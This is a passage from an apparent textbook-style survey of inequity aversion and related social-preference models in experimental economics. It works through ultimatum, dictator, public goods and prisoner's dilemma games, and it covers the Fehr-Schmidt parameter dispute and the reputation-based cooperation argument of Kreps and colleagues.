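They illustrate this with a small change to the game with competing proposers. The responder may now choose any offer, and the proposer who made it may then withdraw it, leaving everyone with nothing. The change makes no difference if proposers are selfish or altruistic, because they would never withdraw. But suppose there are two proposers, and one with α = 1 and β = 0.6 has offered $8 out of $10. Letting the offer stand gives him a utility of −1.6, compared with 0 if he withdraws it, so he would withdraw. He would let an equal split stand. A responder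 who expects this may prefer an offer of $5 to one of $8, which gives the proposers less reason to outbid each other.

The gift exchange game gives workers a similar power, because the worker who gets the job can change the gap between her payoff and the firm's through her effort. If the wage is low enough to leave her behind, she supplies the minimum. If it puts her ahead, extra effort narrows the gap. Suppose a unit of effort costs her $1 and earns the firm $5. The gap then shrinks by $6, which is worth 6β to her, so she works harder if β is above 1/6. A selfish firm may therefore gain by paying a high wage even when plenty of people would take the job for less. Fehr and Schmidt infer that fairness should matter more in labour markets than in most goods markets, where buyers have no comparable way to respond after the deal.

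### What one extra competitor does

In *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008) tested this mechanism by adding competitors to the ultimatum game a few at a time. Each of the 238 participants, all students in Zurich, played one version for 20 rounds, with random rematching and 100 units to divide in each round. The researchers predicted offers using the mix of α and β values that Fehr and Schmidt chose in 1999 to fit earlier ultimatum games.

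| Players | Self-interest predicts | Inequity aversion predicts | Average accepted offer, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposer, one responder | 0 to 1 | 43.4 | 41.1 |
| One proposer, two responders | 0 to 1 | 17 | 18.8 |
| One proposer, five responders | 0 to 1 | 4 | 13.8 |
| Two proposers, one responder | 98 to 100 | At least 98 | 77.8 |

Adding a second responder more than halved the average accepted offer. Self-interest cannot explain the drop, because selfish proposers would already offer a single responder almost nothing. Inequity aversion predicts the drop well. However, the first row is a weak test because the parameters came from the same kind of game. The predictions of 17 and 4 are also the highest of several possible equilibrium offers. With five responders, the average offer was well above even the highest prediction, although the most common offer was 5.

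Responders also behaved as the model predicts. For an offer of a given size, a responder was about 27 percentage points less likely to reject when she had one competitor than when she had none, and 53 points less likely when she had four. Responders who said they expected all their competitors to reject were about 37 points more likely to reject than those who did not. Once the analysis controlled for this belief, the number of competitors had no significant effect.

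This pattern counts against the idea that responders are selfish and reject offers by mistake. Mistakes should become rarer as they become more expensive, and rejecting costs the most when all the other responders reject, because accepting would then secure the money for certain. But the belief result is only a correlation. The beliefs were not randomly assigned, and someone who intends to reject may assume that others feel the same way.

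The model did badly in games with two proposers, who kept far more than it predicted. Fischbacher and colleagues explain the difference by allowing for errors. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones but sometimes choose badly, and everyone takes this into account. If a rival may bid too little and the responder may occasionally take the lower bid, offering the whole sum no longer makes sense. In the two-proposer experiment, proposers earned the most by offering 65 or 70.

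Fischbacher and colleagues kept the 1999 preferences, added a single measure of how error-prone people are, and fitted the resulting model to all four games together. The model matched the spread of offers closely and fitted better than a model of selfish, error-prone players in all 100 resampled data sets. Competition thus affected fair-minded responders in line with the theory, but the model had to include errors to explain how much the competing proposers kept.

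Cooper and Kagel raise a different doubt about the explanation of market games, which assumes that players compare themselves with everyone present. But in three-player ultimatum games run by Kagel and Wolfe, responders rejected low offers about as often when rejection gave a bystander a prize as when it left the bystander with nothing.

### Gifts between nothing and half

The linear model fails most plainly in the dictator game, where it leaves no room for the many gifts between nothing and half.

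Fehr and Schmidt's repair is to make utility concave in the amount by which a player is ahead, so that each extra dollar of advantage bothers her more than the last. One way to do this is to add a squared term to the penalty. If D is the gap in the dictator's favour, her utility becomes

U = x − βD − kD².

Giving another dollar costs her $1 and narrows the gap by $2, which is worth 2β + 4kD. She keeps giving until this falls to 1, which leaves a gap of

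D = (1 − 2β)/(4k).

With $10 to divide, β = 0.3 and k = 0.02, the remaining gap is $5, so she gives $2.50. If k is 0.005 instead, she gives nothing, and if β is 0.5 or more, she gives half. Differences in β and k between people can now produce all the common choices.

The market results still hold when inequity aversion is non-linear. Competing proposers still offer the whole sum, and one responder who does not mind being behind is still enough to bring the offer down to zero. But Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that non-linear inequity aversion is harder to work with. Each person has another parameter, and a single dictator choice is not enough to separate it from β. The share a dictator gives also depends on the size of the sum, which it does not under the linear function. The dictator who gives $2.50 out of $10 would give $47.50 out of $100, because she always leaves herself $5 ahead.

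Even with curvature, equal splits still require a β of at least 0.5. Cooper and Kagel cite Julio Rotemberg's objection that this much altruism is implausible, since someone with a β above 0.5 would rather give a dollar to a poorer stranger than keep it.

### Comparing oneself with the average

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, developed a rival model in which people care about their own money and their relative standing. The name stands for equity, reciprocity and competition. A player's utility is

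Uᵢ = Uᵢ(xᵢ, σᵢ), with σᵢ = xᵢ/(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

Here σᵢ is her share of the total payoff, or 1/n if the total is zero. For a given amount of money, she is happiest when her share is 1/n, so that she has the average payoff. For a given share, she is at least as happy with more money as with less. Like the Fehr-Schmidt function, this function can explain why some dictators give and some responders reject low offers.

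ERC can explain gifts between nothing and half, but not dictators who give exactly half. Near an equal split, a slight inequality barely lowers the dictator's utility, while an extra cent still raises it, so a dictator who values money always keeps a little more than half.

ERC's use of shares also causes difficulties when an experimenter changes the payoffs. Colin Camerer imagined an ultimatum game in which a rejection leaves each player with 10% of what the proposal would have given them. Rejecting reduces the responder's money without changing the shares, so under ERC she accepts every offer. Under the linear Fehr-Schmidt function, rejection shrinks the gap along with the payoffs, so she rejects the same offers as in the ordinary game.

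With three or more players, the ERC and Fehr-Schmidt models can imply different preferences over what the others receive. In the earlier example, a player has $6 while the others have $10 and $2. If $2 moves from the poorest player to the richest, the others have $12 and $0. She still has $6, a third of the total, so her ERC utility stays the same. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, her Fehr-Schmidt utility falls from 3 to 1.5, because the gap between her payoff and each of theirs has grown.

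Charness and Rabin tested this difference by letting a participant choose between 575 units for each of three players and 600 for herself with 900 and 300 for the others. Her share is one third either way, so ERC predicts that she takes the 600. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, the unequal option is worth 600 − 150(α + β) to her, so she prefers the equal split if α + β is above 1/6. In the experiment, 54% chose the equal split.

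The models also differ in whom they predict a player will want to punish. Suppose she has $4 and the other two players have $10 and $1. Under ERC, she is equally willing to destroy a dollar of the richest player's money or the poorest's, because either would raise her share from 27% to 29%, closer to an equal third. Under the Fehr-Schmidt model with α = 1 and β = 0.5, her utility rises by 0.5 if the richest player loses a dollar and falls by 0.25 if the poorest does. Fehr and Schmidt argue that ERC therefore cannot explain why cooperators in public goods games punish free riders rather than one another.

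## Solving public goods games with inequity-averse players

In the linear public goods game, each dollar in the common fund pays each of the n players a return of a, which is between 1/n and 1. Since the fund pays everyone the same amount, the gap between two players' payoffs equals the gap between their contributions, so someone who gives $3 less than another player ends up $3 ahead.

### How one free rider ends cooperation

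A contributed dollar costs the giver 1 − a. At best, it also narrows her lead over every other player by a dollar, which is worth β to her. Contributing nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, her best choice whatever the others do, if

a + β < 1.

A player with a higher β contributes only if enough others do. Suppose k players give nothing and the rest all give the same amount. A contributor who holds back a dollar saves 1 − a and falls less far behind the k free riders, but she moves ahead of the other contributors. Weighing these effects, she keeps contributing only if

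k/(n − 1) ≤ (a + β − 1)/(α + β).

A larger α makes the right-hand side smaller, so the more she dislikes being behind, the fewer free riders she tolerates. Because α is at least as large as β, and β is below 1, the right-hand side is below a/2. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that if k/(n − 1) is above a/2, nobody contributes in equilibrium, however inequity averse the other players are.

Suppose four players have $10 each and a = 0.5. If all four have α = 1 and β = 0.6, they can sustain full contributions and earn $20 each. A player who held back a dollar would gain 50 cents but lose 60 cents' worth of utility from being ahead. If a selfish player replaces one of them and keeps his $10, he ends with $25 and the contributors with $15 each. For each dollar a contributor then holds back, her utility changes as follows.

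| Effect of holding back $1 | Change in utility |
|---|---|
| More money | +0.50 |
| Less far behind the free rider | +0.33 |
| Ahead of the two other contributors | −0.40 |
| Total | +0.43 |

She stops contributing, the other two do the same, and everyone ends with $10. Even a player with α and β both just below 1 would gain about 17 cents per dollar held back. A higher return on the fund makes cooperation easier to sustain. At a = 0.75, a player with β = 0.9 keeps contributing alongside one free rider in a group of four, but only if her α is at most 1.05.

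In nearly all the experiments Fehr and Schmidt surveyed, one player with a + β below 1 is enough to rule out any contributions. The model therefore accounts for the large majority who gave nothing in the last round, but not for the substantial contributions in early rounds. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that an equilibrium theory cannot explain how play changes over time. Even players who all have cooperative preferences may not cooperate. For example, four players with a β of 0.9 might all give nothing, because anyone who contributed alone would lose money and fall behind.

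### One player who will punish

Adding punishment gives the game a second stage, in which players see all the contributions and can pay c to reduce someone else's payoff by a dollar. Fehr and Schmidt call a player a "conditionally cooperative enforcer" if she is willing to contribute when everyone else does (a + β is at least 1) and dislikes earning less than others so much that she will punish anyone who doesn't contribute.

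Suppose there is one enforcer, the other players are selfish, and one of them gives less than the rest. Each dollar of punishment narrows the enforcer's gap with him by 1 − c, and she punishes until they have the same payoff. It also costs her c and puts her c behind each of the n − 2 contributors who leave the punishing to her. Punishing is worthwhile if

α(1 − c)/(n − 1) > c + α(n − 2)c/(n − 1),

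which simplifies to

c < α/[(n − 1)(1 + α)].

For four players and an enforcer with α = 1.5, the limit is 1.5/(3 × 2.5) = 0.2. In the example with $10 each and a = 0.5, a lone free rider again has $25 and the others $15. If the enforcer does not punish him, her utility is 15 − 1.5 × 10/3 = 10. Punishing him until their payoffs are equal has the following results.

| Cost of destroying $1 | Enforcer and free rider each end with | Enforcer's utility |
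|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $13.89 | 12.78 |
| $0.20 | $12.50 | 10.00 |
| $0.30 | $10.71 | 6.43 |

The enforcer punishes if deducting a dollar from a free rider costs her 10 cents, is indifferent at 20 cents, and does not punish at 30 cents. At 10 cents, a selfish player would earn $13.89 by free riding and $20 by contributing, so he contributes. One enforcer can thus make three selfish players contribute, although one selfish player could stop three inequity-averse players from cooperating when nobody could punish.

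A high α makes a contributor want to close the gap with a free rider, which has opposite effects in the two games. Without punishment, she can only stop contributing, whereas with punishment she can bring his payoff down to hers. The more she dislikes being behind, the more credible her threat to punish him. She still needs a high β, or she would be tempted to free ride herself.

A lone enforcer is less willing to punish in larger groups, because each free rider matters less to her and more contributors avoid the cost of punishing. However large her α, she will pay at most 1/(n − 1) dollars to destroy a dollar of a free rider's payoff, which is about 33 cents in a group of four and 11 cents in a group of ten. Additional enforcers help because they share the cost.

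Punishment can sustain any equal contribution from zero to the whole endowment. If everyone expects contributions of $3, for example, the enforcer punishes anyone who gives less, and nobody gains by giving more. Fehr and Schmidt expect players to settle on full contribution because it is the only outcome that is both equal and efficient.

### Punishment in the laboratory

Fehr and Schmidt estimated that punishment in Fehr and Gächter's groups of four cost roughly 0.2 tokens per token destroyed. At that cost, one player with α of at least 1.5 and β of at least 0.6 could sustain full cooperation, as could two players with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6.

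Contributions rose as soon as players gained the option to punish and fell as soon as they lost it, which suggests they anticipated punishment. Eight of the ten fixed groups ended with average contributions above 19 of the 20 tokens, while the other two ended at 13.5 and 10.5. Multiple equilibria could also explain the scattered contributions in reshuffled groups, since strangers have no shared history to help them choose one.

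Nobody punishes in the model's equilibrium, but real players punished often and heavily. In the fixed groups, people who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to remove about two thirds of their income for the round.

These costs can outweigh the gains from cooperation. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the return on contributions and the price of punishment. They ran 360 versions with 7,100 participants. In the main wave of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everyone contributes fully. The effect on efficiency ranged from a 43% gain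 to a 44% loss across settings. Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of how punishment would affect a group. This fits the idea that players need to agree on one of many possible contribution levels, although the model does not explain how they do so.

Evidence on why people punish poses a more direct challenge to inequity aversion. An inequity-averse player punishes to close a payoff gap, so she should never pay a dollar to destroy a dollar, which leaves the gap unchanged. In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) tested this in a three-player prisoner's dilemma with a punishment stage. When each token spent on punishment destroyed only one token of a defector's payoff, 60% of cooperators still punished defectors. They spent about two and a half times as much on punishment as cooperators in another treatment, where each token destroyed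 2.5 tokens. Falk and his co-authors conclude that the main motive was retaliation.

By contrast, about a third of defectors punished cooperators when each token they spent destroyed 3⅓ tokens of the cooperator's payoff, but only one of 46 punished anybody when each token destroyed only one. They seem to have wanted to increase their lead, a taste that Fehr and Schmidt's model leaves out. The cooperators' choice of target also counts against ERC, in which people care about their share of the total. Cooperators almost always punished defectors, even when punishing another cooperator would have improved their own share more cheaply.

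People who are willing to cooperate are not always willing to punish, and vice versa. Albrecht, Kube and Traxler classified 628 people on both and found many conditional cooperators who did not punish and many free riders who punished other people's free riding. The conditional cooperators may have too low an α to punish. The free riders are harder to explain, because someone who contributes nothing is never behind when the punishment stage begins. In a further experiment, a group's cooperation depended more on having people who punished free riding than on having conditional cooperators.

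### Matching the other player's move

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an inequity-averse player with a β above 0.4 matches the other player's move. Her utility is 5 − 5β from defecting on a cooperator and −5α from cooperating with a defector. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, she gets 3 from cooperating with a cooperator and 2 from defecting, while against a defector she gets 1 from defecting and −5 from cooperating.

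| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | −5 |
| She defects | 2 | 1 |

When two such players choose simultaneously, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. Cooperating is risky, so a player with α = 1 cooperates only if she is at least 86% sure that the other player will too. With α = 4, she needs to be at least 95% sure. If she knows that the other player is selfish, she defects.

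Moving in sequence removes much of this uncertainty. A selfish first mover who knows that the second mover will match him chooses between payoffs of 3 and 1, so he cooperates. If he doesn't know the second mover's type, he cooperates when the chance of meeting a matcher is above one third. A first mover with α = 1 needs a chance above three quarters, because being exploited is worse for her. Under these assumptions, selfish people are more willing than inequity-averse people to make the first cooperative move. The model also explains why, in the studies Fehr and Schmidt cite, first movers cooperated more often than players who chose simultaneously.

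Matching should also depend on the payoffs, because defecting becomes more attractive as the gain from it rises. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had 290 people play eight sequential dilemmas online. Mutual cooperation always paid 500 each, while defecting on a cooperator paid the second mover an extra 100 or 300. The β needed to return cooperation ranges from 0.17 to 0.48 across the games. Someone with a β of 0.3 would return cooperation in the four games with the smaller gain and defect in the other four.

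More than 70% of participants changed their second-mover strategy at least once. The share who cooperated only if the first mover did ranged from 27% to 48% across games. Participants did this more often when they gained less by defecting and when defecting cost the first mover more, as inequity aversion predicts.

Selfish players could produce the same pattern if they make more mistakes when those mistakes reduce their payoff less. Baader and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 64 games to estimate each person's social preferences and error rate. About 66% of second movers put a significantly positive weight on the other player's payoff. Another 12% always took the larger payoff for themselves, and 6% always returned cooperation. The results support some concern for others, but they do not distinguish inequity aversion from other social preferences.

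### How many people cooperate if others do

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured conditional cooperation directly. They put 44 students into groups of four to play a single time, gave each of them 20 tokens and set *a* at 0.4. Everyone first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table with how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, a die roll determined whose table would count, while the other three made their ordinary contributions, so any entry in the table could cost real money.

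| Type | Number of people | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 (50%) | Gave more as others gave more |
| Free riders | 13 (30%) | Gave zero throughout |
| Hump-shaped | 6 (14%) | Gave more until others averaged about 10, then gave less |
| Other | 3 (7%) | No common pattern |

For these payoffs, the linear Fehr-Schmidt model predicts that anyone with a β below 0.6 contributes nothing. It predicts that anyone with a higher β exactly matches the others' contributions if they all give the same amount. Only four participants matched the average throughout, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less.

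Inequity aversion could explain part of this shortfall. If the other three give 4, 6 and 8 tokens, a player with a β above 0.6 gives 4, because giving a fifth token would leave her earning less than the lowest contributor. Someone who knows only that the average is 6, and suspects that contributions vary, may therefore give less than 6. The linear model cannot explain the hump-shaped pattern this way.

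Later studies mostly agree on the main types. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications totalling more than 7,000 observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, while very few people contributed regardless of what others did. According to *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in FORRT's replication catalogue, Herrmann and Thöni found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia but a different mix of other types. Some participants may look like conditional cooperators only because they misunderstand the game.

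If most people give a little less than others, cooperation breaks down even if nobody becomes more selfish. Suppose three conditional cooperators each give 90% of what the other members of their group averaged in the previous round, and the fourth member gives nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens each, their individual contributions fall to 6, then 3.6, and below 1 by the sixth round. Fischbacher and Gächter's *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009) attributes the decline in real experiments mainly to this wish to contribute less than others.

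Outside a one-shot game, selfish players may also match others' cooperation. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025), in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studied five-person dilemmas in which some players did not know their place in the sequence but saw what their immediate predecessors did. A self-interested player may then cooperate after seeing cooperation, hoping that later players will do the same. Anwar and colleagues estimated that around 30% of participants behaved this way and that most were free riders. In an earlier public goods experiment that gave players the same information, Anwar and Georgalos found mostly conditional cooperators and few free riders, so the share of each type depends partly on the game.

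### When some players start with more

The games so far give every player the same endowment, so equal contributions produce equal payoffs. This is no longer true if one player starts with $30 and another with $10. If the poorer player gives half and keeps $5, the richer player must give $25, or 83% of his endowment, to equalise their payoffs. Inequity aversion therefore predicts that richer players who cooperate will give a larger share of their endowments than poorer ones.

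Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, found the opposite when they pooled data on 7,650 participants from 24 experiments. Richer players gave a smaller share than poorer players, and their share fell further as endowments became more unequal, while the poorer players' share did not change significantly. This pattern was absent in the first round, which suggests that it emerged as players reacted to one another. Suchon and Théroude explain the results with a model in which people value money and want to give about the same percentage as they expect others to give. Matching a given percentage costs richer players more money, so they fall further short of it.

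## Modelling a population of mixed types

Most of the solutions so far assume that players know one another's preferences, which anonymous strangers do not. The usual way to solve a game without that knowledge is to treat each player as a random draw from a population. Everyone knows each type's share of the population, but each player knows only her own type for certain. A strategy now specifies what every type would do, and in equilibrium each type maximises her expected utility given the population shares and the other types' strategies. Economists call this a Bayesian game, because players use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about an opponent after seeing a move.

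### Making an offer to a stranger

Fehr and Schmidt described a population of four types.

| Share of people | α | β | Smallest share accepted | Best offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

They chose these numbers to match the ultimatum game. Some responders in every experiment reject offers close to half, so they gave 10% of people an α of 4. They judged that at least another 30% insist on a third of the money and roughly 30% on a quarter, while the rest accept anything. They then worked out β from proposers' offers. About 40% of proposers offer half, 30% offer between 40% and 50%, and 30% less than 40%.

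A proposer who knows the population shares needs to consider only the four acceptance thresholds and an equal split, since any other offer costs more without raising the chance of acceptance. With $10 to divide, the options are as follows.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Expected payoff if selfish | Expected utility if β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | $3.00 | 2.25 |
| $2.50 | 60% | $4.50 | 3.75 |
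| $3.33 | 90% | $6.00 | 5.25 |
| $4.44 | 100% | $5.56 | 5.28 |
| $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 | 5.00 |

A selfish proposer therefore offers a third, although 30% of responders would accept an offer of zero. If the sum is 1, a proposer whose dislike of being ahead has weight β gets an expected utility of 0.6 − 0.3β from offering 1/3 and 5/9 − β/9 from offering 4/9. These are equal when β is 4/17, or about 0.235. Proposers with β between 4/17 and 0.5 offer 4/9, and those with β above 0.5 offer half.

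The middle type, with a β of 0.25, prefers offering $4.44 to offering $3.33 by less than three cents' worth of utility. If 9% rather than 10% of people had an α of 4, she would offer $3.33.

### Using the same types in other games

Fehr and Schmidt then asked whether this population could also produce the results of four other games. The market game with competing proposers cannot test the assumed mix of types, because the model predicts the same outcome for any mix.

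With competing responders, one responder with α = 0 is enough to reduce the offer to zero. If 30% of people have α = 0, the chance that a group of five includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In the experiment by Güth and colleagues, 71% of responders were willing to accept zero by the final round, and another 9% would accept 2% of the sum.

In a typical public goods game with four players and a return of 0.5, one player with a β below 0.5 is enough to rule out any contributions. Only 0.4⁴, or 2.56%, of randomly formed groups contain no such player. The model therefore predicts that almost everyone contributes nothing, whereas 73% did so in the final rounds of experiments.

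In the game with punishment, Fehr and Gächter's groups of four can sustain full cooperation if one player has α = 4 or two have α = 1, provided those players also have a β of at least 0.6. A group falls short if all four players have α below 1 (a probability of 0.6⁴, or 13.0%) or if one has α = 1 and the other three have less (4 × 0.3 × 0.6³, or 25.9%). The remaining 61.1% of groups meet the condition. Fehr and Schmidt considered this roughly consistent with the 80% of players who contributed everything.

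This calculation depends on which values of α and β go together. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the two were perfectly correlated, which they admitted was unrealistic. But no other pairing is possible given the shares in their table, because the model requires that β not exceed α. The 40% of people with a β of 0.6 must therefore be the 40% with an α of 1 or 4, and the 30% with a β of 0.25 must be those with an α of 0.5.

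The value of 0.6 in the table is harder to justify, because offering half in an ultimatum game shows only that a proposer's β is at least 0.5. Fehr and Gächter's public good had a return of 0.4, so a player is willing to contribute only if her β is at least 0.6. If Fehr and Schmidt had chosen 0.59, the predicted share of cooperative groups would have been zero.

### The dispute over the table

In his pamphlet *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, Shaked (2005) accused Fehr and Schmidt of choosing their parameters from the same games they claimed to explain. He pointed out that β also had an upper limit. If it were above 5/6, a proposer facing five responders would voluntarily share equally, and the predicted 83% would fall to 50%. The ultimatum data are consistent with any β from 0.5 up to 1, but fitting the other two games requires a value between 0.6 and 0.83. Shaked also objected that Fehr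 and Schmidt had called their test "rather crude" in 1999 but later described its predictions as "quantitatively accurate".

In the journal article *Experimental economics*, the game theorist Ken Binmore and Shaked (2010) used inequity aversion as a case study to argue that the field should tighten its standards. They complained, among other things, that Fehr and Schmidt had changed the distribution for three later papers on employment contracts. In those papers, 60% of people were selfish and 40% had α = 2 and β = 0.6.

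Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed to have found the only distribution that fits the ultimatum game. They agreed that there were many degrees of freedom in choosing one, and did not object to Binmore and Shaked calling this "parameterization". They said they had used the same two types in all three contract papers because solving those games with four types was very tedious, and that the papers were meant to interpret the results rather than test the theory. Whatever the distribution, the model predicts that employers do better by promising a voluntary bonus after the work than by paying a generous wage in advance, and this is what happened. The simplified model came close to the average effort under bonus contracts (5.4 predicted, 5.2 observed) but underestimated the average bonus (6.2 predicted, 10.4 observed).

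The simplification would matter in the ultimatum game, though. A responder with α = 2 accepts only offers of 40% or more, so a selfish proposer with $10 can offer $4 and keep $6 for certain, or offer nothing and have a 60% chance of keeping $10. His expected payoff is $6 either way. The two-type model therefore cannot rule out offers of zero, which real proposers hardly ever make.

Both sides conceded some points. Binmore and Shaked accepted that social preferences exist, and that inequity aversion predicts the two market games and the public goods game without punishment no worse than self-interest does. When Shaked revised the pamphlet, he dropped his claim that Fehr and Schmidt were wrong about how many free riders it takes to rule out contributions. Fehr and Schmidt suggested that a misprinted inequality sign had misled him, and their proof does support their version. In a rejoinder,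 Binmore and Shaked denied that they had withdrawn their other criticisms, saying that the published ones were a selection from a much longer list. They added that neither reply to their article had challenged any of their facts.

In the second reply, *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) argued that economists need speculative models as long as others then test them. They compared the table's averages, 0.85 for α and 0.315 for β, with later estimates. The average α was between 0.31 and 0.95 in three studies of students, but 1.89 in a sample of Dutch adults. They acknowledged that nobody had yet compared the whole distribution with estimates from data, and that experiments designed as strict tests do not support the model.

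Shaked's main objection stands, because the ultimatum data do not imply a β of 0.6. The 61.1% therefore shows that the model can accommodate cooperation under punishment, but not that it predicted it. Binmore and Shaked also criticised Fehr and Schmidt for using results from fixed groups, where cooperation was highest. Fehr and Schmidt answered that lower contributions in reshuffled groups would not contradict the model, which allows any common level of contribution. This defence is valid, but it also means the experiment could hardly have refuted the model.

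Another of Shaked's objections is less serious. Fehr and Schmidt proved their result about punishment for groups in which everyone except the enforcers is selfish, and only about 20% of groups drawn from their table are like this. The rest contain at least one person with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. But these people have even less reason to free ride than selfish players do, because punishment would cost them money and they would also dislike being behind any contributors who had not paid to punish.

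The 2.56% is more robust than the 61.1% because it depends only on how many people have a β above 0.5. But it leaves a gap of more than 20 percentage points between the predicted and observed shares of free riders, which Fehr and Schmidt attributed partly to randomness in people's choices. Fischbacher and colleagues later applied the table unchanged to games with extra competitors. Eckel and Gintis noted that a model combining these preferences with decision errors correctly predicted the direction of every effect of competition. Its figures were accurate for the ultimatum game and for competing proposers, but not for competing responders.

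Binmore and Shaked's own explanation is that people bring social norms into the laboratory and that the framing of an experiment triggers one of them. Fehr and Schmidt objected that, without a theory of which norm applies when, this approach can explain any result after the fact.

### Altruism that depends on the opponent

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player's α and β are the same whoever she faces. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, proposed that people are kinder to those they believe to be kind. Each player has an altruism coefficient t between −1 and 1, which only she knows. Her utility is xᵢ + θxⱼ, as in the simple altruism model, but her weight on the other player's money also depends on his coefficient:

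θ = (tᵢ + λtⱼ)/(1 + λ), with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1.

The opponent's character makes no difference to a player when λ = 0 and matters as much as her own when λ = 1. She cannot observe his character, tⱼ, so she has to infer it from his moves. A greedy demand in an ultimatum game therefore costs her money and also leads her to infer that the proposer is probably spiteful.

Levine fitted the model to the final round of the ultimatum games that Roth and colleagues ran in four cities. He grouped the 130 demands into three levels, out of $10.

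| Proposer keeps | Share of proposers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 28% | 100% |
| $6 | 52% | 82% |
| $7 | 20% | 65% |

Overall, responders rejected 16% of these proposals. Fehr and Schmidt's table implies a rate of only 3%, because only selfish proposers risk rejection and just one responder in ten rejects their offers.

Levine assumed one type for each of the three demands and called the types altruistic, normal and spiteful. Spiteful responders reject both the $6 and the $7 demand. The 65% acceptance rate at $7 requires some normal responders to accept and others to reject, so they must be indifferent between accepting $3 and getting nothing. If λ is zero, then 3 + 7θ = 0, so θ is −3/7. But a proposer with that much spite would get a utility of 3.71 from demanding $7 and only 3.43 from demanding $6, so the normal type would not make the $6 demands that define it. A fixed weight cannot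 explain both choices, because rejecting $3 takes more spite than normal proposers seem to have.

A positive λ solves this problem, since normal players are then more spiteful towards someone who has just demanded $7. Levine settled on a λ of 0.45, with coefficients of −0.9 for the spiteful type, −0.22 for the normal type and 0.29 for the altruistic type. Each type then places the following weight on an opponent's dollar.

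| Player | Spiteful opponent | Normal opponent | Altruistic opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful (20%) | −0.90 | −0.69 | −0.53 |
| Normal (52%) | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Altruistic (28%) | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The ultimatum game reveals little about how generous the altruists are, so Levine took their coefficient from Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's centipede game. Two players alternate, and on each turn a player either takes 80% of a pot, leaving the other player 20%, or passes, which doubles the pot. If both are selfish, the first player takes the money immediately, but only 8% did. A player who reaches the last move can take $3.20 and leave $0.80, or pass and get $1.60 while the other player gets $6.40, and 18% passed. Levine reasoned that by then both players would be altruists if either was willing to pass, and that the last mover would be indifferent if 3.20 + 0.80θ = 1.60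 + 6.40θ, which gives a θ of 0.29.

Levine then tested his model on the earlier moves, with no parameters left to adjust. Players lost an average of about 1.5 cents per game by departing from the best moves under his model, compared with 14.5 cents under a model in which everyone is selfish.

He also applied the same three types to Isaac and Walker's public goods games. The model predicts that nobody contributes when the return on the fund is 0.3, and that the altruists, 28% of players, contribute everything when it is 0.75. In the final round, groups of four contributed 0% of their tokens at the lower return and 29% at the higher one, while groups of ten contributed 7% and 24%. The model matches these totals well but not the individual choices, because most contributors gave only part of their tokens. The groups stayed together throughout, so players may have been responding to one another's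 past behaviour.

The model's main weakness is how much spite it needs. With Levine's parameters, 72% of people would pay to make an average stranger poorer, and nobody would give anything in a dictator game. With the same parameters, the ultimatum game has equilibria in which every proposer demands $7 and others in which every proposer demands $8. Rotemberg, in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, suggested instead that people become angry only with those who fall short of a minimum level of altruism. He argued that this explains ultimatum and dictator results, including the many equal splits, with more plausible parameters than Levine's or Fehr and Schmidt's.

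### Selfish players who imitate cooperators

People cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas that they know will end after a fixed number of rounds. If they all knew one another to be selfish, they would defect in the last round whatever had happened before. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same argument carries back to the first round. But if types are mixed and players judge one another's types by their moves, a selfish player may gain by behaving like a cooperator, which could explain the cooperation.

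In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a little uncertainty about the other player can break this chain of reasoning. Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and 5% of people cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good. Everyone else is selfish. The first selfish player to defect reveals that he is selfish, and both players defect from then on.

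Imagine that nobody has defected yet and N rounds remain. A selfish player can defect now, or keep cooperating until the other player defects or the last round arrives. Against one of the cooperators, defecting now earns 5 and then 1 in each later round, while waiting earns 3 in every round but the last and then 5. Waiting therefore earns 2(N − 1) more. Against another selfish player, waiting can cost at most 3. This happens if the other player defects one round later, so that the player who waited gets 3 and then 0 instead of 5 and then 1. If p is the chance of facing a cooperator, waiting is better whenever

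2(N − 1)p > 3(1 − p).

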